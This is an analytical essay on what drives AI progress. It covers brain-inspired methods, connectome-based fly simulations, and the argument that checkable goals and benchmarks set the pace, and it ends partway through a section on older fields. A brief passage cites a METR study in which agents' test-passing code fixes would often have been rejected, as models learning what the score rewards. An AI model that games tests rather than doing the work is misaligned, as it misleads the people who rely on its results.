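This idea clearly came to AI from the study of the brain, but in idealised form. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1943 framework "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. Even a maggot has a neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the more the body stretches, so its signal varies by degree. Engineers still found the simplification very useful. Backpropagation, which made networks with many layers trainable, did not come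 directly from neuroscience, though Hassabis and colleagues note that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists was the first to appreciate its importance for intelligence.

**Convolutional networks.** In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to a particular pattern of light in a particular place. Hubel and Wiesel later described complex cells, which respond to a pattern across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, a neural network from 1980, alternated layers modelled on the two types of cell. LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and a much larger descendant, AlexNet, transformed image recognition in 2012.

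This is probably the best case for learning from the brain. The recordings came first, Fukushima set out to model them, and the resulting design led its field for years. Yet much of the design's efficiency comes from an assumption that the recordings contradicted. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If 10,000 units each cover a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, separate filters would need 250,000 weights, but one shared filter needs 25. Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed from one another, so a more faithful copy would have lost this saving. The regions the cells responded to varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, and many of the cells responded to only one eye.

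It also took 32 years to get from the neocognitron to AlexNet. Zador and colleagues suggest that the long delay between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and its use in AI may reflect a lack of common aims between neuroscience and AI. DiCarlo's MIT School of Science essay gives a simpler explanation, that by 2012 computers had become fast enough to train these networks on millions of images. If so, the design came from studying the brain, but when it became useful depended on computing power and data.

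**Temporal-difference learning.** Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this method of reinforcement learning in the 1980s. Instead of waiting for the final reward, a program corrects each prediction as soon as the next one differs from it. In the notation of the Bellman equation, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose a dog has learned that a bell predicts food, so the bell has a value of 1. An experimenter then turns on a light before the bell and gives no food. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The light gains value although food has never followed it. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning and had observed it in animals long before this learning rule existed.

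Sutton and Barto knew the research on animals well. Their 1981 model of conditioning did not use the temporal-difference method, but in 1990 they used the method to explain largely the same data. The advance came from a clearer understanding of the engineering problem rather than from new facts about animals. Neuroscience later took the idea from AI, and in 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons resembles $\delta$, rising when a reward is better than predicted and dipping when a predicted reward fails to arrive.

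Hassabis and colleagues count temporal-difference learning as a debt to neuroscience, but they define neuroscience broadly enough to include psychology. Under a narrower definition it is a debt to the study of behaviour, and a partial one. (Sutton himself later argued against building AI by imitating human thought.)

In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and training on them in order can make a network forget what it learned earlier. The system therefore stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, a method called experience replay. Hassabis and colleagues say the method was "directly inspired" by a 1995 theory of memory, in which the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them during sleep and rest so that the cortex can learn from them slowly.

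However, the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had already described experience replay for reinforcement learning in 1992. The theory of memory may well have encouraged DeepMind to use the technique, but it can't have been the origin. Hassabis and colleagues also expect neuroscience to raise confidence in algorithms that engineers already have, and this example is closer to that.

**Attention in transformers.** Animals shift their attention from one part of a scene to another, and some image-recognition systems of the early 2010s imitated this by taking a series of glimpses. Attention in language models came instead from machine translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who led that work in 2014, later recalled thinking of how his eyes moved back and forth between two texts in translation exercises at school. His inspiration was therefore a memory of doing a task rather than a finding about the brain,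 and his co-author Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing.

In a transformer, each word gets three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The network compares a word's query with the key of every word $j$ and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. The Transmitter notes that this measures how strongly pairs of words are related, whereas attention in a brain selectively adjusts processing according to expectations or intentions. It also requires multiplying two sets of signals by each other, which would be awkward for neurons. Zador and colleagues themselves say only that the brain "loosely inspired" attention-based networks.

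### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics argue that so few ideas passed directly from brain to machine because recordings of neurons don't show the principle behind them, so researchers need a theory before they know what to look for. Neuroscientists took many of their best theories from other fields. Information theory led to accounts of how the senses encode signals efficiently, and statistical mechanics led to models of memory. If researchers can recognise a computational idea in the brain only when they already have it, the brain is more useful for testing ideas than for supplying them.

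Defenders of learning from the brain can answer that no sensible person expects every detail to transfer, so the inspiration will always be loose. But this answer makes it harder to test the claim that studying the brain drives AI progress. If defenders credit neuroscience whenever an AI system resembles the brain and put any difference down to sensible engineering, almost no history of AI could be evidence against the claim.

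The transformer is the sceptics' best example. Before 2017, the leading networks for language were recurrent. They read words one after another and carried an internal state forward, somewhat as brains do. Transformers have no recurrence and no internal clock. They process a whole passage at once, mark each word with its position, and keep track of earlier steps by adding their output to the text they read. The design that made today's language models possible therefore moved away from the brain. It also removed a problem with training recurrent networks, in which the error signal faded or exploded on its way back through a long text.

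None of this rules out a more modest role for neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues argue, and even sceptics accept, that it is a good sign for an algorithm if engineers invent it and neuroscientists then find it in the brain. Such matches can mislead, though. Momennejad describes studies in which the inner layers of convolutional networks predicted activity in the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects. But the same kind of network would misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice, so the resemblance was far from complete.

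### Do the remaining gaps need biology?

NeuroAI's supporters can accept much of this history and still argue that future progress in AI depends on learning from the brain. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* lists data efficiency, energy efficiency and flexibility among the lessons.

Earlier versions of the list are now out of date. In 2018 DiCarlo's essay said that no artificial system could use language to communicate, write poetry to express how it feels or create mathematics. By late 2026 language models converse fluently, prove new theorems and write poetry, though it is unclear whether they feel anything. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that language models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense, and that a growing number of researchers doubted that scaling up would fix AI's limitations. Models have since become far better at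 reasoning, mostly through more computing power, better training and reinforcement learning. Zador and colleagues also expected an artificial beaver to come before abstract mathematics, but the mathematics came first.

Forward engineering has therefore won DiCarlo's race so far, at least for language and mathematics. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much more accurate than his account of how people would reach it. But forward engineering has also had far more resources. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, while companies have spent vast sums on language models.

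Roboticists cannot yet fully reproduce the dexterity of animals in machines. In November 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese report from a neuroscience conference, quoted the neuroscientist Helen Yang on that dexterity. Studying how brains control bodies could plausibly help, although better robots may also come from more training data.

A child hears about 100 million words by adolescence, while developers train leading models on more than 10 trillion pieces of text, about 100,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the child's efficiency, because children also see, touch and experiment, evolution prepared their brains in advance, and the model ends up knowing far more facts. The models' inefficiency with data is mostly in the original training, since a trained model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its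 weights.

The brain also uses less energy, but the gap is hard to measure fairly. Zador and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so GPT-3's training took at least 285 times as much. But one trained model can serve millions of people, and Quanta Magazine asks whether the brain's total should include hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

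Zador and colleagues attribute part of the brain's energy efficiency to sparse signalling. A neuron uses much more energy when it fires than when it is silent, and typical neurons in the cortex may fire less than once a second. Ordinary AI chips gain little from sparse signals because they are built to multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. Developers would need different chips as well as different algorithms to benefit fully.

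Continual learning, the ability to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, has already produced a brain-inspired method. Imaging of living brains showed that some connections grow larger during learning and then resist change, which seems to protect what the animal has learned. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, published in 2017, imitates this. When a network that has learned task A starts on task B, the method minimises

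$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value after task A, and $F_i$ estimates how much the weight mattered for that task. $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the protection, which acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

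This comes close to copying a known mechanism, but it has not become standard in large language models. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, which is a form of replay. They still improve leading models mainly by training and releasing new versions, and AI agents rely on written notes between releases. A method that let a model learn safely from every day's work would be valuable, and the brain proves such learning is possible.

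The remaining items on the list are mostly about efficiency. The original claim was that AI needed the brain to become capable, and it has shifted to the claim that studying the brain could help researchers reach the same capability with less data and energy. Such savings would still be progress, and researchers could express the compute saved as a compute-equivalent gain.

### Where whole-brain emulation stands

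A connectome is a wiring map of a nervous system. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

The fruit fly is the most advanced animal with a complete brain map. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published its main results from mapping an adult female's brain. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues added a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the male map the largest brain map to date. Except for the rounded neuron totals for zebrafish, mice and humans, the figures for the other animals come from Zanichelli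 and colleagues and are from 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete, for several individuals |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 (female brain); 166,700 (male brain and nerve cord) | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

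The cost of mapping neurons has fallen from about $16,500 each for the original worm map to about $100 each in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron could be higher for mammals, whose neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Simulations based on these maps can do more than one might expect. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues that gives every neuron identical properties. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is simply

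$$w_{ij} = g A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons), with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, and $g$ is a single constant that the researchers fitted by trial and error. Even so, whole-brain models of the fly have correctly predicted how some circuits for feeding and grooming respond. That is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about behaviour, at least in an animal whose brain varies little between individuals.

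Other projects have added simulated bodies. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms under the control of the 139,255-neuron map. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that this fly cannot form memories because the connections between its neurons never change. A team at the Janelia Research Campus included more anatomical detail. According to 许, the researchers linked each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the activity in one group of its neurons resembled recordings from live flies.

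Matching neural recordings is stronger evidence than matching behaviour, because a trained network can produce convincing movement whatever brain is attached to it. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes connecting the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. An artificial neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked like a real fly, although worms have no legs and the combination has no biological meaning. On similar grounds, Mineault criticises many of the virtual flies that people posted online in September 2026, some of which appeared to play video games.

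A connectome also leaves out much of what an emulation needs. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured signals between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The best simultaneous recordings in any animal cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons, and they are too slow to catch individual spikes. Models still largely omit the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and researchers only partly know the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken.

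Kurzweil expected researchers to be reverse-engineering the human brain by now. They have complete wiring diagrams for worms and flies, but no faithful emulation of either. Whole-brain emulation therefore doesn't explain the recent pace of AI. If anything, AI has helped emulation research, by making the fly maps affordable.

### What would count as evidence

The fly maps might still help AI in return. In Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the neuroscientist Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the map, says that the fly performs sophisticated computations with few neurons and little energy, and that its architecture could inspire more efficient artificial systems.

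To support the view that brain science drives AI progress, a finding about the brain would have to lead to a large, measured gain in a leading model. The finding would have to come before the engineering idea, with a record of how one led to the other. The gain would have to hold against a well-tuned rival, since many of the apparent twofold gains from new optimisers came from comparisons with poorly tuned ones. The biological detail would also have to matter. For example, a controller based on the fly's wiring would have to outperform the same controller with a worm's wiring or with the connections shuffled at random.

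Convolutional networks came closest to meeting this standard, with a traceable finding and a large gain, though the gain came half a century after the finding. More recent candidates have shown much smaller gains. Quanta Magazine reports preliminary work from 2024 in which Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University made artificial neurons fire at different rates, as real ones do, and found that the networks learned better. Anyone with enough computing power could test whether that improvement holds in a large language model.

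## The case that the choice of goals sets the pace

Convolutional networks and the Newton–Schulz iteration were both decades old before they had much effect on AI. People who think that goals set the pace of AI argue that, as in these cases, capable methods often exist for years before anyone applies them to the right problem, so the speed of progress depends on what researchers decide to pursue and how they measure success.

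Supporters of this view have mostly argued from cases in which they think the field chose its goals badly and success came late as a result. Slow computers also explain some of these delays, so the cases don't prove much.

### Racing fruit flies

In the mid-1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists used *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, because it is cheap to feed and breeds a new generation in two weeks. They studied it to understand heredity, not to produce better flies, and Kronrod hoped that researchers would learn about intelligence from chess in the same way.

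John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked the comparison but complained that computer chess had become more of a sport than a way to do science, with too much effort going into fast hardware and programming tricks (McCarthy, 1988). In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) divided chess programmers into sportsmen and businessmen, and said neither group had much reason to publish its methods. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, imagined geneticists who had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies for racing, and who would have learned some science but would mainly have "very fast fruit flies".

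McCarthy's main example was forward pruning. Early chess programs picked out a few promising moves and ignored the rest, as people do. These programs sometimes discarded a good move, so around 1969 programmers gave up pruning and had the computer examine every move. The programs then played better, but this worked only because a chess position offers about 40 moves. Looking four moves ahead means checking about 2.6 million sequences. In Go, which can offer 361 moves, it means checking up to 17 billion. Programmers who wanted to win the next tournament were right to drop pruning, but they stopped learning how a machine might choose what to consider.

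He also thought that programs needed to partition a position, analysing parts of the board separately and then considering how they interact. On a chessboard 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as on a standard board, but programs like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply.

McCarthy turned out to be partly right. AlphaGo used a neural network to pick promising moves, which is a learned form of forward pruning. But he had written that partitioning was "absolutely necessary for Go", and nobody programmed AlphaGo to do it. If its network learned something similar, that came from general training. Computing power had already made up for another missing idea in chess. In 1974 Hans Berliner used a chess position to argue that programs needed a global strategy. McCarthy asked entrants at the 1989 computer chess championship to try the position, and every program solved it by brute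 force within 20 seconds.

McCarthy proposed severely limiting computing power in competitions, for example to one second per move on a single design of machine, so that only better ideas could win. The NanoGPT speedrun, with its fixed chips and published code, produced Muon, an optimizer that developers of much larger models now use. It is only one contest, but it supports McCarthy's belief that a competition's rules affect whether others can use the results.

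Funders choose goals too. By McCarthy's account, the US defence research agency DARPA cancelled a robotics project in 1971 because the researchers couldn't promise quick results, and paid the same people to work in a different field. Eighteen years later, other researchers still cited the group's papers from 1970 and 1971 as significant advances, but not those from 1973 to 1975. This is a better comparison than most because the people and the funder stayed the same while the goal changed. However, it covers only one group, and McCarthy was not a neutral judge.

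### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought the whole field had made a similar mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2006) argued that researchers had mostly given up on building a thinking machine and turned to separate, loosely related problems. Their solutions mixed general principles with domain-specific tricks, and Wang thought the two were almost impossible to separate. Wang concluded that collecting more such solutions would never produce general intelligence.

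Wang distinguished what a system can do from what it can learn to do, and thought intelligence was a matter of learning. Once researchers fix a set of test problems, someone can design a program that does well on those problems and can do nothing else. Wang therefore wanted to measure how far and how fast a system's abilities change with experience.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made this idea more exact in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet pointed out that developers can buy skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games. Its victory says little about how quickly it could have learned a different game. Without some weights and other details, Chollet's measure is

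$$\text{intelligence} \approx \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

In Chollet's measure, priors are what the developers built in, experience is what the system took in while practising, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that practice. Suppose two programs with almost no built-in knowledge reach the same score on an equally unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. A leaderboard would show a tie, but if experience grows in proportion to the hours, the faster learner scores about a thousand times higher on Chollet's measure.

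Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them through the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method can find those. So he also published a practical test called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

Wang's and Chollet's arguments are about what AI should aim at, and they bear on the pace of progress only if aiming at skill is a slow way to get general ability. That was plausible in 2006 and in 2019, but it has become harder to defend because language models became far more general than earlier systems largely through training on one measure, prediction loss, that looks quite narrow.

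Some researchers did adopt the broader goal early. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an overview that Wang still updates, traces their work from a book project in 2001 and a workshop of about 40 people in 2006 to a later conference and journal. Yet the most general systems in use today came from companies that trained large neural networks. Wang's colleagues had far less money and computing power, so this was not a fair test of their goal, but it does suggest that a good goal is not enough.

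### From a score to a faster pace

The choice of goal can change the speed of research, mainly because some goals make results quicker to check. Suppose a team wants a model to write code that passes a set of tests. Every attempt gets a score within seconds, and no person has to judge it. The team can train the model on that score, and can also try fifty changes to its training method and keep the few that raise the score most. In slides for a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers base every training decision the course covers on benchmark numbers, including which mix of data to use and which version of the model to release.

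Investors and other researchers can also see from a rising score that an approach is working, which brings money and people to the problem and allows more attempts. Startups now specialise in building reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks and receive scores. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people from such startups and from AI laboratories for a guide to the subject in January 2026.

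The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks, such as a sudoku, are easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. A task suits training if people agree on what a good answer is and checking one takes only seconds. It also helps if many answers can be checked at once, and if the check closely matches an answer's real quality and can rank answers rather than just pass or fail them.

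Some tasks are easy to attempt but hard to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can make certain tasks easier to check by first writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. Choosing a goal therefore includes the work of making it checkable.

Wei's example of an ideal target is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing answers, scoring them and improving the best ones. It may learn nothing that helps with other problems, which was Wang's complaint. Wei replies that this doesn't matter when the problem is unsolved and valuable, because one good answer is enough.

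The law is hard to disprove, because if a checkable task resists AI for years, a defender can say that it wasn't solvable. Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he adds that benchmarks that don't meet most of his conditions for easy verification would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Even next-word prediction meets most of the conditions, since the text supplies the answer at once. Because the law covers nearly everything developers have trained AI to do, it can't easily explain why progress was faster in some years than in others.

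### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Checkable goals matter most directly in training reasoning models. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes how developers give a pretrained model problems to solve. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, writing out its reasoning each time. A checker looks only at the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each attempt with the average for the group:

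$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. $A_i$ takes the place of $R - b$ in the policy gradient formula, with the group's average reward as $b$. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so $A_i$ is 0.75 for the successful attempts and −0.25 for the failed ones. The program makes every step of the successful attempts somewhat more likely and every step of the failed ones somewhat less likely.

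The model can learn to reason without being shown how. If it double-checks its arithmetic more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, training will make double-checking more common. That habit may then help with problems outside the training.

If all eight attempts fail, however, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. When each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

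$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts per group, about 90% of groups are useful when the success rate is 25%, about 8% when it is 1%, and fewer than one in a thousand when it is one in 10,000. The goal and the checker are the same each time, but the amount the model can learn differs by a factor of more than a thousand. Better pretraining can raise the initial success rate, so a goal that was useless for one model may work well for its successor.

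The checker must also be reliable. Suppose it rewards every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right 1% of the time. Only about one in six rewarded answers will be correct, so training will mostly reinforce mistakes.

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers verifiability the best predictor of what developers can train AI to do well. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that the model must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts efficiently. These conditions are much easier to meet in software than in a chemistry laboratory or a political negotiation.

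### When the methods are ready

*The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, is probably the clearest recent statement of the case for goals. Yao still thinks that methods mattered more for most of AI's history, because they were harder to invent and more widely useful than benchmarks. For example, *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, showed the method's value on a translation benchmark from 2014. By Yao's count, the paper had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the benchmark had about 1,300.

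Yao also describes a case in which researchers had a good goal and still failed. OpenAI's early plan was to turn games, websites and eventually the whole computer into environments for reinforcement learning. This produced agents that played Dota well, but agents trained in one domain could not use their skills in another, and OpenAI never came close to building one that could use a computer. The agents lacked the general knowledge that a model gets from pretraining on text.

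In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2 to play text adventure games. It needed millions of steps to improve at one game and could not carry its skill over to the next. Yao thought people do better because they can think before choosing a command such as opening a chest. They can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that the locked chest may contain one. A model that writes such thoughts before it acts can use what it learned from text in a game it has never seen.

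By 2025, Yao believed that developers had a recipe for a wide range of tasks: pretraining, scale, and reasoning with reinforcement learning. A specialised method might improve results on one task by 5%, while the next general reasoning model might improve them by 30% without targeting it. Yao therefore argued that researchers would do better to look for valuable problems that the recipe could not yet solve.

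He argues that existing tests hide some of those problems. In most benchmarks, an agent works on a task alone until it finishes, although a customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Most benchmarks also score each task separately, so agents get no credit for remembering earlier tasks, whereas a software engineer gets better at working on a company's code over months. Developers who compete on these benchmarks have little reason to work on memory, however useful it would be.

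Yao calls the gap between high benchmark scores and modest economic effects the "utility problem". Better tests might narrow it, but companies can also be slow to adopt a new tool for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

Yao's 30% figure counts against the view that goals set the pace, since those gains came on tasks that developers had not targeted. His argument works better as a claim about timing. The choice of goals could do little to speed progress while methods were weak, but it may matter much more once one method works on almost any task whose results can be checked.

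### General intelligence as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's most famous goal is a poor one. That goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI with broadly human-level abilities. They want the field to pursue many specific goals instead, whereas Wang wanted it to return to general intelligence.

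"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" names six traps, including the "Illusion of Consensus", in which people use the same term for different aims and assume that they agree. "Supercharging Bad Science" happens when a vague goal leads to vague experiments that no result could refute. "Presuming Value-Neutrality" means treating a political or ethical choice as purely technical, and "Generality Debt" means relying on a flexible tool to put off decisions about what it is for. "Normalized Exclusion" means giving some disciplines and communities no say in the goals.

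The "Goal Lottery" has most to do with the pace of progress. Luck, available hardware or financial incentives can lead a field to adopt a goal that it can't justify on its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of researchers who chase top benchmark scores for money and prestige, even when the scores predict little about real use. They also point to the decades in which the field neglected deep learning while industry invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules.

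They are also wary of Chollet's solution, ARC. It was meant to draw researchers away from narrow skills, but publicity and competition can turn it into another leaderboard.

Most of this argument concerns whether AI research is heading in a good direction, and a badly chosen goal could still produce fast progress. But the way models are trained gives it some support. Developers can't train a model directly on "AGI" because they have no way to check for it. They train on substitutes such as prediction loss, mathematics problems and software tests, which determine what the models practise. The broad goal may still help by attracting investment and encouraging companies to build one general model instead of many narrow ones.

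### Uneven results

If progress follows targets, companies with different priorities should produce models with different strengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI also calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering with 167 to Astra's 164.

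Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores would predict, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics results within a point of their general scores.

If each company had its own targets, one would expect a lasting difference between them. Such a difference doesn't prove that the targets caused it, since the companies also have different data and methods. The ranking in software also depends on the tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score, 62, on its index of coding agents. Within that index, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol 56% to 37% on one benchmark but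 lost 68% to 72% on another.

The differences are also small compared with overall progress. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, Fable's three-point lead in software equals less than three months of progress. But mathematics and software are both fairly easy to check, so comparing them can't show how much progress slows on tasks that nobody can check.

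A study METR published in March 2026 addresses that question more directly. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI agent fixes a problem in an open-source program and automatic tests decide whether the fix works. METR asked people who maintain such programs to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human work.

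Maintainers care about things the tests don't cover, such as whether the code is readable and whether it breaks something else, so the result fits the idea that models learn what the score rewards. But the agents couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would. They also came from 2024 and 2025, and the share could be quite different for the models of late 2026.

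In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe the same problem on a larger scale, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Wei predicted a similar "jagged edge", where AI is much better at whatever people can check. Some of the chasm could come from measurement, though. If people can't easily tell a good business strategy from a mediocre one, they may not notice when AI gets better at writing strategies.

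### Direction or speed

Sceptics accept that goals affect which abilities improve, but deny that they affect the overall rate. They think a company can put the same computing power and methods into mathematics or software, and total ability will grow about as fast either way. The ECI scores fit this view quite well, because the models differ by a few points across domains while all of them rise together. OpenAI's early agents fit it too, since a good goal achieved little until pretraining had improved.

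Defenders reply that pursuing a goal in one area can speed up progress in many others, because it can lead to methods that work far beyond that area. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and most language models and many image systems now use it. The yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, made clear how much better convolutional networks were than rival methods.

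It is hard to know which goals will speed up progress. Researchers worked on chess for decades and produced little that was useful elsewhere in AI, while work on Go led to methods that combined learning with search. One difference is that chess programmers had only 40 moves to consider at each turn and could get better results by searching faster, whereas Go programmers had to find a way to select moves. A goal may be most productive when no easy, specialised method scores well on it.

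It is also hard to tell how much the goal mattered. Someone might have invented the transformer while working on speech or on summarising documents, perhaps only a year or two later. If so, the choice of translation as a goal brought the invention forward slightly but hardly changed the long-run pace. The case for goals is stronger where a method's advantage would not have shown without the right test, as might have happened if convolutional networks had been tested only on small collections of images.

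### Tasks nobody trained for

The two sides make different predictions about tasks that developers neither train on nor measure. If goals set the pace, AI should improve slowly at such a task until a company adopts it as a target, then quickly. If methods and computing power set the pace, AI should improve at neglected tasks at roughly the same time as at other tasks. Defenders who argue that methods transfer between tasks would expect something in between, with good progress on neglected tasks that need the same skills as the targets and little on those that don't.

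The evidence is mixed. Models kept improving on the coding benchmark WeirdML, but with no clear speed-up when reasoning models arrived. That looks like general progress without the extra gain that comes when developers target a benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test, puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra*, noze quotes two scores from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Astra scored 63% in the ordinary setup and 99% with a new adapter, the software that connects the model to the games. It also outperformed people on 96% of the levels.

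Even a score of 63% on games a model has never seen is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI learns only what developers train it to do. But ARC has been a well-known target since 2019, so developers knew what kind of challenge to expect even if they didn't know the games. The adapter also makes the result harder to interpret, because it raised the score from 63% to 99% without making the model itself more capable.

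In a cleaner experiment, researchers would keep a checkable task secret while they tested several years' worth of models on it, then make the task public. Steady improvement across the models tested in secret would favour methods and computing power. Flat scores followed by a sharp rise in the first models trained after the task became public would be much better evidence that the choice of goals sets the pace than anything available so far.

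## How fast algorithms improve in older fields of computing

People have been improving chess programs, logic solvers and planning software for decades, and the goals have hardly changed. The rules of chess are the same as they were in 1960, and a logic puzzle from 1994 still has the same answer. A change of goal therefore can't explain much of the progress in these fields, which leaves better programs and faster machines as the main causes. Researchers can often separate the two by running an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one.

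### Six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents evidence on how quickly programs had improved in six fields. It relies on whatever measure was already in use in each field.

| Field | Measure | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (SAT solving) | Time to solve competition problems | 5–15% a year |
| Chess and Go | Playing strength | Chess about 50 rating points a year, Go about one stone |
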